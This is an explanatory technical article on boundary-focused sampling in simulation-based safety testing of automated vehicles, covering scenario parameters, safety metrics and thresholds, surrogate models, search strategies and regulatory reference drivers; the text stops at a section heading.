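# Boundary-focused sampling in simulation-based safety testing

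## Scenarios, safety metrics and hazardous domains

Boundary-focused sampling is a way of choosing which simulations to run to test the safety of an automated system, usually a self-driving car and sometimes an aircraft function. Engineers can simulate only a tiny share of the situations the system might meet, so the method places many of the runs near the boundary between acceptable and hazardous behaviour in order to map it.

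Engineers test automated vehicles in simulation because road driving alone cannot supply enough evidence of safety. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that it would take more than 11 billion miles of driving to show, with 95% confidence, that an automated system is 20% safer than the average human driver. Some situations, such as a pedestrian crossing right in front of the car, are also too dangerous to stage. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. Manufacturers will have to demonstrate safety through simulation as well as track tests and real-world trials, and their virtual test tools will have to meet credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

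### The cut-in example

*Make Full Use of Testing Information* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulates a cut-in, a manoeuvre in which a vehicle ahead in the adjacent lane moves into the lane of the car being tested. The system under test is the car together with the driving software that controls it, which is built into the commercial simulator Virtual Test Drive. The car starts at 30 m/s (108 km/h) in the left lane of a motorway, and the other vehicle begins its lane change three seconds into the run. Wu and colleagues kept these two values fixed and varied three others: the starting gap between the vehicles (30 to 110 m), the other vehicle's speed (20 to 30 m/s) and the time it takes to change lanes (2 to 3 s).

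*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) defines three kinds of scenario. A *functional scenario* describes a situation in words, such as "a vehicle cuts in ahead of the car". A *logical scenario* describes it with parameters and gives each a range, like the three ranges above. A *concrete scenario* picks one value from each range, such as a gap of 50 m, a speed of 22 m/s and a lane change of 2.5 s. Only a concrete scenario can run in a simulator, and a logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many of them.

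The cut-in's *parameter space* is a three-dimensional box, with one dimension for each parameter, and every point in it is a concrete scenario. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) defines a logical scenario as a mapping that assigns a concrete scenario to each point $x$ of a parameter space $X \subset \mathbb{R}^n$, where $n$ is the number of parameters. The paper also distinguishes what a tester specifies before a run from what happens during it. The point (50 m, 22 m/s, 2.5 s) determines how the run starts and how the other vehicle moves, but not how the system under test responds. If the manufacturer changes the braking software, the same point can produce a different outcome, so a map of hazards applies to only one version of the system.

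### Metric, threshold and boundary

After each run the tester needs a number for how close it came to harm. That number is the *safety metric*, written $f(x)$. Wu and colleagues used DNDA, a normalised risk indicator based on the area in which the car can drive. It rises towards 1 as the situation gets worse and equals 1 at a collision. They took the highest value that DNDA reached in a run as the result of that run, and counted the run as hazardous if the result exceeded 0.8. The value 0.8 is the *threshold*, written $f_b$. All hazardous concrete scenarios together form the set

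$$H = \{x \in X : f(x) > f_b\}.$$

This set may be one region or several separate ones. Each connected region is a *hazardous domain*, and its edge, where the metric crosses the threshold, is the *boundary*. In the cut-in scenario, which has three parameters, the boundary is a surface. With two parameters it would be a curve, and with one parameter a single value.

For some metrics, lower values mean greater danger, so the inequality is reversed. One example is *time to collision*, the time left until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their present speed, which equals the gap divided by the closing speed. Its hazardous set is $\{x \in X : f(x) < f_b\}$. A search formula written for DNDA will concentrate runs in the safest part of the space if it is applied unchanged to time to collision. Negating both the metric and the threshold corrects this.

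Wu and colleagues picked out the two hazardous runs that lay farthest apart in the hazardous domain they had identified:

| | Starting gap | Other vehicle's speed | Lane-change time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 31.48 m | 23.53 m/s | 2.96 s |
| Run 2 | 48.72 m | 20.03 m/s | 2.02 s |

Both runs start with a time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) of about 4.9 s. In the second run, the gap is about 50% longer and the other vehicle changes lanes much faster, but the car closes in at 9.97 m/s rather than 6.47 m/s. Wu and colleagues found the same fault in both runs: the car held its speed while the other vehicle entered its lane, and braked only when the lane change was almost over. They conclude that scenarios within one hazardous domain share a cause, so an analyst need study only one from each domain. That would save a great deal of work if it held generally, but two runs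 from a single domain are weak evidence for it.

Some systems return only a pass or fail result instead of a graded score. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network that detects runways in camera images for an aircraft on approach. They varied the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway, and each run showed only whether the network detected the runway. Such a system still has a boundary between failures and successes, but a single run gives no indication of how near that boundary is.

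Judging whether a vehicle is safe also takes more than a good metric. De Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, point out that measures like time to collision rate the danger in an individual scenario, while judging the whole system requires combining many scenarios and other kinds of measure, including how often each situation arises. Choosing a metric and a threshold is a separate problem.

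### Why testing every combination fails

The obvious way to find $H$ is to lay a grid over the box and run the simulation at every point. Wu and colleagues did this for the cut-in so that they could check their search method against the results. They used 30 values for each of the three parameters, for a total of $30 \times 30 \times 30 = 27{,}000$ runs. If the values are evenly spaced and span each range, neighbouring values differ by about 2.8 m in gap, 0.34 m/s in speed and 0.03 s in lane-change time.

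Three parameters is very few, however. Menzel and colleagues remark that a full description of a truck alone might add its dimensions, weight and engine power, and a realistic cut-in could also vary the road's curvature, its grip or the weather. Each added parameter multiplies the number of runs by 30. Suppose a run takes ten seconds of computing on one machine:

| Parameters | Runs | Computing time |
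|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27,000 | 3 days |
| 4 | 810,000 | 3 months |
| 5 | 24.3 million | 8 years |
| 6 | 729 million | 230 years |

With a thousand machines running in parallel, a grid can cover only about two more parameters in the same time. Researchers call the growth in the number of simulations as parameters are added the "dimensionality explosion". A coarser grid needs fewer simulations but can miss a small hazardous domain. If the aim is to find the boundary, most simulations are wasted even on the fine grid, because it samples deep inside the safe region as densely as near the boundary.

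With a grid, the tester also can't use early results to choose later points, because all the points are fixed before the first run. An adaptive search works in rounds. It starts with a few runs spread over the space, uses the results to decide where to run next, and repeats until the budget runs out or the results stop changing much. Each decision requires an estimate of what would happen at untested points.

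### Surrogate models

Engineers get that estimate from a *surrogate model*, a statistical model that they fit to completed runs and use to predict the results of new ones. If the car came dangerously close at a gap of 40 m and kept a comfortable distance at 60 m, with everything else equal, a reasonable surrogate will predict a result in between at 50 m. A prediction takes a small fraction of the time of a simulation, so engineers can use the surrogate to scan thousands of candidate points and simulate only the most useful ones.

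Many kinds of model can do this. Wu and colleagues trained a neural network on bird's-eye pictures of the vehicles' paths. The *Gaussian process* is a common choice because, at every untested point, it gives both a predicted result (the mean) and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is (the standard deviation).

A Gaussian process rests on an assumption about how results at different points relate to one another. Points close together should give similar results, and the similarity should fade with distance. A formula called the *kernel* sets how fast it fades. The one that Moss and colleagues used is

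$$k(x, x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{|x - x'|}{\ell}\right),$$

where $|x - x'|$ is the distance between two points, $s$ is the standard deviation before any runs, and $\ell$ sets how far the influence of a run reaches. (For the cut-in, the tester would first have to put metres, metres per second and seconds on a common scale.) Let $m$ be the result that the tester expects before any runs, $\mathbf{y}$ the list of results so far, $K$ the table of kernel values between all pairs of tested points, and $\mathbf{k}$ the list of kernel values between the new point $x$ and each tested point. For a simulator that always returns the same result for the same point, the mean and the variance at $x$ are

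$$\mu(x) = m + \mathbf{k}^{\top} K^{-1}(\mathbf{y} - m), \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}^{\top} K^{-1}\mathbf{k}.$$

With a single run, the calculation is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose the tester expects a DNDA of 0.5 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the first run returns 0.9. At a nearby point, where the kernel gives a correlation of 0.8 with that run, the mean rises to $0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.82$ and the standard deviation falls to $0.2 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.12$. At a distant point with a correlation of 0.1, the mean rises only to 0.54 and the standard deviation stays at almost 0.2. With a threshold of 0.8, the chance of a hazardous result under the model is about 57% at the nearby point and about 10% at the distant one.

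The formula for the variance does not include the results $\mathbf{y}$, so once the tester has fixed the kernel, the uncertainty depends only on where the runs lie. The standard deviation is therefore only as trustworthy as the kernel. If an emergency brake fires at one gap but not at a slightly longer one, the true result may jump between two neighbouring points, and a kernel that assumes smooth change will give a wrong prediction there with a small standard deviation. Moss and colleagues chose their kernel because it allows more variation between neighbouring points. Computation also limits the number of runs, because the time to fit a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of that number. Fitting ten times as many runs takes about a thousand times the computation.

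### Exploration

*Exploitation* means running simulations where the model already predicts something of interest, while *exploration* means running them where little is known, in case a separate hazardous domain lies there. Without exploration, a search that always ran the point with the worst predicted result would keep sampling near the first hazard it found and might never sample elsewhere.

A *scoring rule* can combine the two. The upper confidence bound, a standard rule that Moss and colleagues use to introduce the subject, picks the point with the highest value of

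$$\mu(x) + \lambda\,\sigma(x),$$

where the tester chooses $\lambda \geq 0$. Take the two points from the example again. With $\lambda = 1$ the nearby point scores 0.94 and the distant one 0.74, so the search stays near the known hazard. With $\lambda = 4$ the scores are 1.30 and about 1.34, and the next run goes to the distant point. No value of $\lambda$ is right in general, because the right amount of exploration depends on how many hazardous domains there are, which the tester does not know. This particular rule also favours the highest predicted metric values, and those tend to lie in the interior of a hazardous domain. A search for the boundary needs a different score.

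### Finding, mapping and estimating

The score a tester needs depends on the purpose of the test. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) sets out the standard division into three tasks: finding any failure (*falsification*), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. This list does not include mapping the boundary, which Moss and colleagues treat as an objective with its own scoring rule, which they call boundary refinement. For sampling, the first two tasks can be grouped together, which leaves three aims: finding failures, estimating the probability of failure, and mapping the boundary.

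In the simplest case, a tester who wants to *find failures* can stop after one bad run. Run 1 in the table above would be enough, because developers could replay the situation and fix the fault. But they couldn't tell from that run whether a gap of 35 m or 45 m would have been safe.

*Mapping where failures begin* gives the gap at which a cut-in stops being hazardous for every combination of speed and lane-change time, such as a vehicle that cuts in at 23.5 m/s over three seconds. The tester can then describe a hazardous domain by its position and size, instead of having only the scattered points from a list of hazardous runs.

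To *estimate how often failures will occur in use*, the tester needs something that no simulation of the car can provide: the *operational likelihood* $p(x)$, which describes how often real traffic produces each concrete scenario. The probability that a cut-in turns out hazardous is then

$$P = \int_H p(x)\,dx,$$

the share of real cut-ins that fall inside the hazardous set. Volume and probability can differ enormously. A hazardous domain might fill 5% of the box while only one real cut-in in 10,000 lands in it, if drivers seldom pull across so close in front of a faster car. A small domain in the middle of everyday traffic could matter far more.

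Runs gathered to find hazards can mislead when used to estimate failure rates. An adaptive search seeks out hazards, so hazardous runs make up a larger share of its records than of the parameter space, as Wu and colleagues note of their own method. A 40% failure rate in a search of cut-in scenarios therefore doesn't mean that the system would fail in 40% of cut-ins in real traffic. *Importance sampling* can correct for this by weighting each run by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the likelihood of scenario $x$ in real traffic and $q(x)$ is the likelihood with which the search chose it. The correction works only if the search recorded those likelihoods and had some chance of choosing every hazardous scenario that real traffic can produce.

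## Why sampling concentrates on the edge

A tester who knows the boundary of a hazardous domain, and which side is hazardous, knows the result of every concrete scenario without running another simulation. Suppose the cut-in is hazardous at every gap up to about 47 m and acceptable at longer ones. A run at 35 m would almost certainly confirm what the tester already believes, but the result at 47 m could still change the tester's estimate of the boundary.

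A pass-or-fail run yields the most information, one *bit*, when both results are equally likely. If the surrogate model gives a 99% chance of a hazardous result, the expected yield drops to 0.08 bits. One run at an evenly balanced point can therefore be expected to yield about as much information as twelve runs deep inside the domain.

### Halving an interval

Take the cut-in with the other vehicle's speed and lane-change time fixed, so that only the starting gap varies, from 30 to 110 m. A run at 30 m is hazardous and a run at 110 m is acceptable. Somewhere in between the result changes, and suppose it changes only once, at 47.3 m. The tester, who doesn't know this, runs the midpoint, keeps the half that must contain the crossing, and repeats:

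| Run | Gap | Result | Crossing lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 m | acceptable | 30 and 70 m |
| 2 | 50 m | acceptable | 30 and 50 m |
| 3 | 40 m | hazardous | 40 and 50 m |
| 4 | 45 m | hazardous | 45 and 50 m |
| 5 | 47.5 m | acceptable | 45 and 47.5 m |
| … | | | |
| 10 | 47.27 m | hazardous | 47.27 and 47.34 m |

After ten runs, the interval is $80/2^{10} \approx 0.08$ m wide, about a thousandth of the original range. A grid with the same spacing needs 1,023 runs between the two ends. Doubling the precision takes one more run by halving and 1,024 more on the grid.

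Eight of the ten runs lie within 3 m of the crossing because that is where the outcome was still uncertain. The tester followed no rule that favoured the edge. Halving the interval also works on systems that return only pass or fail, like the runway detector. With a graded metric, the tester can often do better than halving, because a DNDA of 0.81 at one end of the interval and 0.5 at the other suggests a crossing close to the first end.

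### Counting cells

When all three cut-in parameters vary over 30 grid values each, there are 900 combinations of speed and lane-change time, and each combination defines a line along which only the gap varies. If every line crosses the boundary once, repeated halving places each crossing between two neighbouring grid values in about five runs, so the whole surface takes about 4,500 runs instead of 27,000. *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017) describes a similar strategy, proposed by Castro in 2007, that divides all the parameters except one into cells, searches along a single line in each cell, and extends the crossing to the rest of the cell by assuming that the boundary is smooth. Starting each search next to the crossing on the neighbouring line can reduce the number of runs further, towards one or two per line.

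A grid with $n$ values for each of $d$ parameters has $n^d$ cells. The boundary has one dimension fewer than the space, so it passes through on the order of $n^{d-1}$ cells, and sampling only those cells reduces the number of samples by a factor of about $n$. The exact count depends on the size and shape of the domain. A cube-shaped domain ten cells wide has $10^3 - 8^3 = 488$ cells on its surface, and a folded boundary would pass through more.

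Savings in practice have been large, though smaller than a factor of $n$ in the one case that is easy to compare. Wu and colleagues stopped their cut-in search after 2,750 runs, about a tenth of the grid. A saving of $n$ would have meant about a thirtieth, but their search also had to explore the rest of the space. *Efficient Exploration of Autonomous Driving System Safety Boundaries* (2026) reports tracing the collision boundary of the driving software Autoware with less than 11% of the grid's runs, across 35 two-dimensional parameter spaces.

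Mapping only the edge reduces the number of runs by a factor of $n$, the same reduction as removing one parameter from the full grid. At ten seconds a run, mapping the edge in a five-parameter space takes about three months, as long as running the full grid in a four-parameter space. Mapping the edge with six parameters takes eight years.

No cleverer choice of points removes this growth entirely. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Level Set Approximation*, study the *level set* of a function, the set of points where it equals a chosen value, which for a continuous safety metric and its threshold is the boundary. They prove that if the value lies strictly between the function's minimum and maximum, the number of points one can place on the level set, all more than $\varepsilon$ apart, is at least

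$$\frac{\kappa}{\varepsilon^{\,d-1}},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant that depends on the function. Smoothness does help. If the slope of the metric changes gradually, a tester can interpolate between runs and use larger cells. In favourable cases, halving the permitted error in the metric then multiplies the number of runs by about $2^{(d-1)/2}$ instead of $2^{d-1}$. With seven parameters that means 8 times as many runs rather than 64, which is a big improvement and still exponential in $d$.

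Bachoc and colleagues analyse an algorithm that extends halving to many parameters. With $d$ parameters, it splits each box into $2^d$ smaller ones, evaluates the function in each, and discards every box in which the function cannot reach the chosen value, given an assumed limit on how fast it changes. Suppose DNDA can change by at most 0.02 per metre of gap. A result of 0.5 then rules out a crossing at 0.8 anywhere within 15 m, while a result of 0.78 rules one out only within 1 m. Early runs far from the edge therefore clear wide areas that need no further runs, and the search uses its remaining runs close to the boundary.

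### A second domain, a soft threshold and unrepeatable runs

The saving depends on having few hazardous domains and finding all of them. In the halving example, suppose there were a second hazardous domain at gaps of 83 to 86 m, perhaps because the car switches from one sensor to another at that range. The first run, at 70 m, is acceptable, so the tester discards everything above it, and the other nine runs fall below 70 m. The final map locates one crossing to within 8 cm but marks the second hazardous domain as acceptable.

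Finding that domain requires runs in places where nothing yet suggests a hazard. Along one parameter, about 27 simulations spaced 3 m apart would cover the whole range. But if the domain takes up the same share of the range in all three parameters, it fills about one part in 19,000 of the box. A grid fine enough to guarantee a hit needs $27^3 = 19{,}683$ runs, and 1,000 random runs would miss the domain about 95% of the time. The number of runs needed for exploration therefore grows as $n^d$, while the number needed to trace a known edge grows as $n^{d-1}$.

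Bachoc and colleagues prove more generally that if the tester assumes only a limit on how fast the metric changes, no deterministic search can guarantee finding the whole level set at a better rate than a uniform grid. A small bump could sit between any points the search has left far apart. The better rate is still possible for well-behaved functions, for example when the hazardous region consists of a finite number of convex pieces (pieces without dents or holes) and the metric has a simple bowl shape in each, but a tester can rarely check such conditions in advance.

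Traffic scenarios are likely to have several domains. *LAMBDA* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that can hit a vehicle braking in front of it, or swerve and collide with one behind. Different parameter values produce the two accidents, so they can form separate domains within the same logical scenario. *From Particles to Perils* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in dense traffic and notes that genetic algorithms, which breed new scenarios from the most dangerous ones so far, often end up in only a few of the domains.

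Edge sampling also assumes that the threshold matters. If DNDA falls by 0.02 per metre near the crossing, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 moves the edge by 5 m. Locating the edge to within 8 cm is then useful only if the tester has a firm reason for choosing 0.8. Where the metric drops steeply, as it may when a car either brakes in time or doesn't, the same change hardly moves the edge, so locating it precisely is worthwhile.

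Finally, a run has to give the same result when someone repeats it. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 benchmark scenarios ten times each in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. In 96 of them (43.6%), the number or type of safety violations changed between runs. One cut-in scenario produced six different outcomes in ten runs, because the other vehicle sometimes pulled ahead of the car before changing lanes and sometimes stayed behind it. In a second simulator, MetaDrive, with a different driving system and simpler traffic, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios varied.

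Halving works poorly with such variation. If the run at 50 m in the table had come out hazardous by chance, the tester would have kept the interval from 50 to 70 m. Every later run would have been acceptable, and the search would have ended between 50.00 and 50.08 m, with the same apparent precision but 2.7 m from the true crossing. Such errors are also most likely near the edge, where a slight change in another vehicle's path can move the metric across the threshold, so edge sampling concentrates runs where results are least reliable.

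One remedy is to define the boundary as the point where the chance of a hazardous result passes 50%, and to repeat runs near it. But telling a 60% chance from a 50% one takes about 100 repeats of a single concrete scenario.

### Searching for the worst case

Many methods instead look for the most dangerous concrete scenario, the point $x^*$ at which the metric is highest. This is usually one point or a handful of points rather than a surface. Bachoc and colleagues point out that the search can therefore take far fewer runs, and in favourable cases the number grows only with the logarithm of the precision. But the runs gather around the peak and leave the extent of the domain unknown.

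Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, tested a motion planner that follows or overtakes a slower vehicle on a two-lane highway. They varied both vehicles' speeds and the distance between them. Of 1,331 runs on a grid, 56 failed because the car left the road and 52 because the planner could not find any valid path at the start. The Bayesian optimization search fitted a Gaussian process to the car's greatest sideways displacement in each run, with 3.5 m as the limit for failure, and looked for the run with the largest value.

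One scoring rule that Awasthi and colleagues tested picked the point most likely to give a worse result than any so far. In the run they plot, new points stayed close to the first failure once the search had found it. This version of the search missed one of the two kinds of failure in five of ten repeats, each with up to 150 simulations.

The scoring rule and the metric both contributed to the problem. When the planner finds no path, the car never moves, so the displacement stays at its starting value of 1.75 m, which the metric rates as perfectly safe. Thompson sampling, a less greedy rule, still found both kinds of failure in all ten repeats with the same metric. It draws a random function that fits the results so far and runs the next simulation at that function's highest point, which spreads the runs more widely.

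Neither version maps how far a failure region extends. The search stopped once it had found one example of each kind of failure, which was possible only because the grid had already shown how many kinds there were.

Wu and colleagues observed the same tendency on a mathematical test function with two circular hazardous domains. Their earlier search kept sampling the centres. After they added a bonus for regions that contain both hazardous and acceptable runs, more samples fell near the edges.

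### How much of a domain lies near its edge

The difference between collecting hazards and sampling the edge shrinks as parameters are added. Take a cube-shaped domain with sides of length 1 and strip away the outer 5% on each side. The core that remains has sides of length 0.9 and a volume of $0.9^d$, so the outer shell holds

$$1 - 0.9^d$$

of the domain's volume:

| Parameters | Share of volume in the shell |
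|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 6 | 47% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

When a tester collects hazards evenly across a domain with two parameters, about four fifths of them fall in the core, so aiming for the edge changes the sample a great deal. With ten parameters, almost two thirds fall near the edge without any aiming. This applies only to a search that spreads its runs through the domain, not to a worst-case search that settles on a peak.

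The same arithmetic makes errors at the edge more serious as the number of parameters grows. A map that places every face of the cube too far in by 5% of the cube's width misses 19% of the hazardous volume with two parameters and 65% with ten. Wu and colleagues saw this effect on a four-parameter test function. The domains they identified covered more than 90% of the true width in almost every parameter, but the match in volume was worse than in their tests with two and three parameters.

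Even so, a large share of runs near the edge doesn't guarantee a good map of it. A ten-parameter cube has 20 faces, so 1,000 hazardous runs spread evenly through it leave about 50 near each face. Each face has nine dimensions, and testing every combination of two values per dimension would take 512 runs. The hazardous runs also all lie on one side of the boundary, so the tester needs acceptable runs just beyond it to locate it precisely.

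## Choosing the metric and the threshold

A boundary search finds the edge of the set of scenarios that the tester has defined as hazardous. The metric determines the shape of that edge and the threshold determines its position, so a tester who chooses them badly can use thousands of runs to precisely locate a boundary that poorly separates safe scenarios from dangerous ones.

### How near a run came to failure

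The simplest metric records whether the car collided. Its meaning is clear, but it doesn't distinguish a car that stopped with 10 cm to spare from one that never came near another vehicle.

Graded metrics distinguish between acceptable runs, but different metrics rank those runs differently. The table shows four moments at which no collision has occurred. The last column gives the deceleration needed to match the other vehicle's speed just before contact. If the other vehicle keeps its speed, this is $v^2/2d$, where $v$ is the closing speed and $d$ is the gap.

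| Situation | Gap | Time to collision | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting behind a stopped car at a red light | 1.6 m | infinite | 0 |
| Following closely, closing at 0.1 m/s | 5 m | 50 s | 0.001 m/s² |
| Closing at 10 m/s | 20 m | 2 s | 2.5 m/s² |
| Closing at 20 m/s | 40 m | 2 s | 5 m/s² |

If distance is the only metric, cars stopping at a red light look dangerous because they are close together. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) tested Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. It counted a run as unsafe if the car came within 1.5 m of the vehicle in front, because a larger threshold would have set off false alarms at traffic lights. At motorway speed, 1.5 m is far too small a gap, so no single distance suits both situations.

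Time to collision deals correctly with the red light, but it is the same in the last two rows even though one needs twice as much braking. It also gives no warning of the tailgating in the second row, where the danger is that the vehicle in front might brake. And the usual formula considers only the gap along the road. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe with an oncoming car that strayed towards its lane. In 20 runs the cars passed without touching. Time to collision fell below 0.1 s in all 20, which put them in the most aggressive of five categories, but the sideways distance between the cars' centres was 1.8 to 2.2 m, which put them in the second most cautious. Neither measure is a good guide here, because time to collision along the road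 would have approached zero however much room the cars left each other, and two cars that are each 2 m wide almost touch when their centres are 2 m apart.

DNDA, the drivable-area score that Wu and colleagues used, can in principle reflect danger from any side because it does not depend on a single gap. Its fixed range from 0 to 1 is convenient for a search. But a threshold of 0.8 has no physical unit, and a tester can't derive it from a braking distance or a reaction time. Every collision scores 1, so the score does not distinguish a scrape from a crash at full speed.

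Awasthi and colleagues measured how much a graded metric helps by testing the motion planner with two metrics, the car's sideways displacement and a status code that recorded only whether the planner had found a path. Until a run happened to hit a failure, the status code gave the surrogate model no useful information, so the search had to scatter its runs. Displacement rose with the speed difference between the vehicles, which drew the search towards the off-road failures early. Of the four combinations of metric and scoring rule, only displacement with Thompson sampling had no unusually slow repeats.

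The gradient helps only if it leads towards the failure the tester is looking for. Displacement does not show when the planner has found no path. Switching to the status code cut the greedier rule's incomplete searches from five in ten to two in ten. In a larger test with six parameters, one repeat using displacement alone needed 472 simulations to reach a case where the planner found no path. Awasthi and colleagues then alternated between the two metrics each round, which reduced both the average number of simulations and its spread. A tester who expects several kinds of failure should probably have a metric for each.

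### How far the boundary moves

Required deceleration makes the effect of a threshold easy to calculate. If a cut-in counts as hazardous when it needs more than $a$ of braking, the boundary lies at a gap of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At a closing speed of 10 m/s, a threshold of 4 m/s² puts the edge at 12.5 m. Lowering the threshold to 3, 2 and then 1 m/s² moves the edge to 16.7, 25 and then 50 m, so equal steps in the threshold move the edge by about 4, 8 and 25 m. Over the whole plane of gaps and closing speeds, halving this threshold doubles the hazardous area until the area reaches the limits of the ranges.

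Changing the metric also changes the shape of the boundary. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, a time to collision of 2 s and a required deceleration of 2.5 m/s² both place the boundary at 20 m. At 5 m/s, the boundary is at 10 m for time to collision and 5 m for required deceleration. At 20 m/s, it is at 40 m and 80 m, respectively. A tester who uses time to collision will therefore flag many slow encounters that need only gentle braking and pass fast ones that need hard braking.

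Some metrics jump at the boundary. Suppose DNDA is 1 at every gap up to 47.3 m, because the car brakes too late, and 0.55 just beyond it. Any threshold between 0.55 and 1 then gives the same boundary, but a result no longer indicates how far away that boundary is. If runs at 45 m and 60 m return 1.00 and 0.54, a straight line between them crosses a threshold of 0.8 at 51.5 m, over 4 m from the true boundary. No run returns a value near 0.8, so a scoring rule that relies on such values does not help, but repeated halving still works.

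Liu and colleagues recorded a jump of this kind when another vehicle turned right in front of the car. The car collided in six of 216 runs and didn't brake in any of those six. One test case ended in a collision when the time to collision at the start was 1.25 s. In its two repeats, which started at 1.26 and 1.28 s, the car braked and avoided a collision. Its peak deceleration went from practically nothing to 2.6 m/s² when the starting time to collision differed by only a few hundredths of a second. An internal value, such as the software's own estimate of the collision risk, might change gradually where the outcome jumps, but a tester who treats the system as a black box can't read it.

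### Thresholds based on what is avoidable

Nobody could prevent some collisions. If a vehicle enters the lane 3 m ahead while travelling 10 m/s slower, the car needs almost 17 m/s² of braking, more than twice what tyres can deliver on a dry road. Counting such a crash against the system is misleading because no change to the software could prevent it. It also makes good and bad systems look more alike, since both fail there, and it draws the search towards a limit that a formula can supply without any simulation. A tester can leave these cases out by redefining the hazardous set as

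$$H = \{x \in X : f(x) > f_b \ \text{and}\ a(x) \leq a_{\max}\},$$

where $a(x)$ is the deceleration that the scenario requires and $a_{\max}$ is the most that the tester expects of a driver. A hazardous domain then has an inner edge, where no driver could cope, and an outer edge, where this system stops coping. Only the outer edge needs a search.

The inner edge depends on who the driver is. The 2020 version of UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires the car to avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in if the time to collision is longer than $v/12 + 0.35$ seconds (with $v$ in m/s) when that vehicle's wheel is 0.3 m over the lane marking. That corresponds to braking at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 s. Guidance attached to the regulation also describes a competent and careful human driver, who notices the other vehicle once it has drifted 0.375 m from the centre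 of its lane, takes 1.15 s to judge the risk and start braking, and needs another 0.6 s to reach about 7.6 m/s². ISO 34502, a 2022 standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, is also based on what a competent and careful driver could prevent.

These drivers give very different results for the two hazardous cut-ins that Wu and colleagues picked out, in which the car closed in at 6.47 and 9.97 m/s:

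| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap needed by an ideal driver (no delay, 7.06 m/s²) | 3.0 m | 7.0 m |
| Gap needed under the Regulation 157 requirement | 5.8 m | 11.8 m |
| Gap needed by the Regulation 157 human driver | 12.0 m | 20.9 m |
| Gap when the lane change began | 12.1 m | 18.8 m |

The last row assumes that the car held its speed for the first three seconds and that the starting gap is the clear distance between the vehicles. An ideal driver who braked at the first sideways movement would have easily avoided contact in both runs. The human driver would have failed in both, because the gap shrinks further before the other vehicle has drifted 0.375 m. Both runs therefore count against the system only if the reference is what was physically possible, not what a human driver could do. A developer has good reason to keep them because better software could have avoided contact, but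 a regulator who asks only whether the car matches a good driver might leave them out.

The newest rules also use a human reference. According to UN News, the regulation for fully driverless vehicles (number 185 in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*) requires them to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that a related draft from January 2026 uses the phrase "competent and careful human driver". A tester cannot locate a boundary from this principle without specifying the driver's reaction time and braking rate. Regulation 157 was on a Council of the EU list of rules up for amendment in June 2026, so a tester should check the current version before copying the 2020 figures.

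#### Graded bands

Instead of a single cut-off, Liu and colleagues sorted scenarios into five bands by the braking they require. They took the limits for the cut-in from 11,701 real cut-ins and from the grip of a dry road:

| Band | Required deceleration | Basis for the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | below 0.27 m/s² | about four in five drivers braked harder |
| Low risk | 0.27–1.96 m/s² | about one in ten braked harder |
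| Medium risk | 1.96–4.41 m/s² | about one in a hundred braked harder |
| High risk | 4.41–7.06 m/s² | grip of a dry road |
| Infeasible | above 7.06 m/s² | |

The test cases came from the three bands between trivial and infeasible, with more from the high-risk band than from the other two. Autoware.Universe passed 6 of 14 kinds of test, including the cut-in, in which it had no collisions in 108 runs.

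The risk bands show how serious a failure is, which a single pass-or-fail threshold would have hidden. When a vehicle turned left across the car's path, the car collided in 75 of 123 high-risk runs, 51 of 78 medium-risk runs and 39 of 96 low-risk runs. The low-risk collisions are the strongest evidence against the system, because most drivers would have avoided them without hard braking or acceleration.

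Required braking is still an imperfect measure of what is avoidable, so the inner edge is an estimate as well. In 63 of those left-turn collisions, the car was within 1.3 m of where the paths crossed, or already there, when the other vehicle began to turn. At 5 m/s, it needed about 1.8 m to stop. Such cases presumably stayed in the test because Liu and colleagues also check whether the car could have avoided the collision by accelerating. In one cut-in, the calculated required braking was 4.88 m/s², but the car braked at about 2 m/s² and did not collide.

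#### Steering and the other driver

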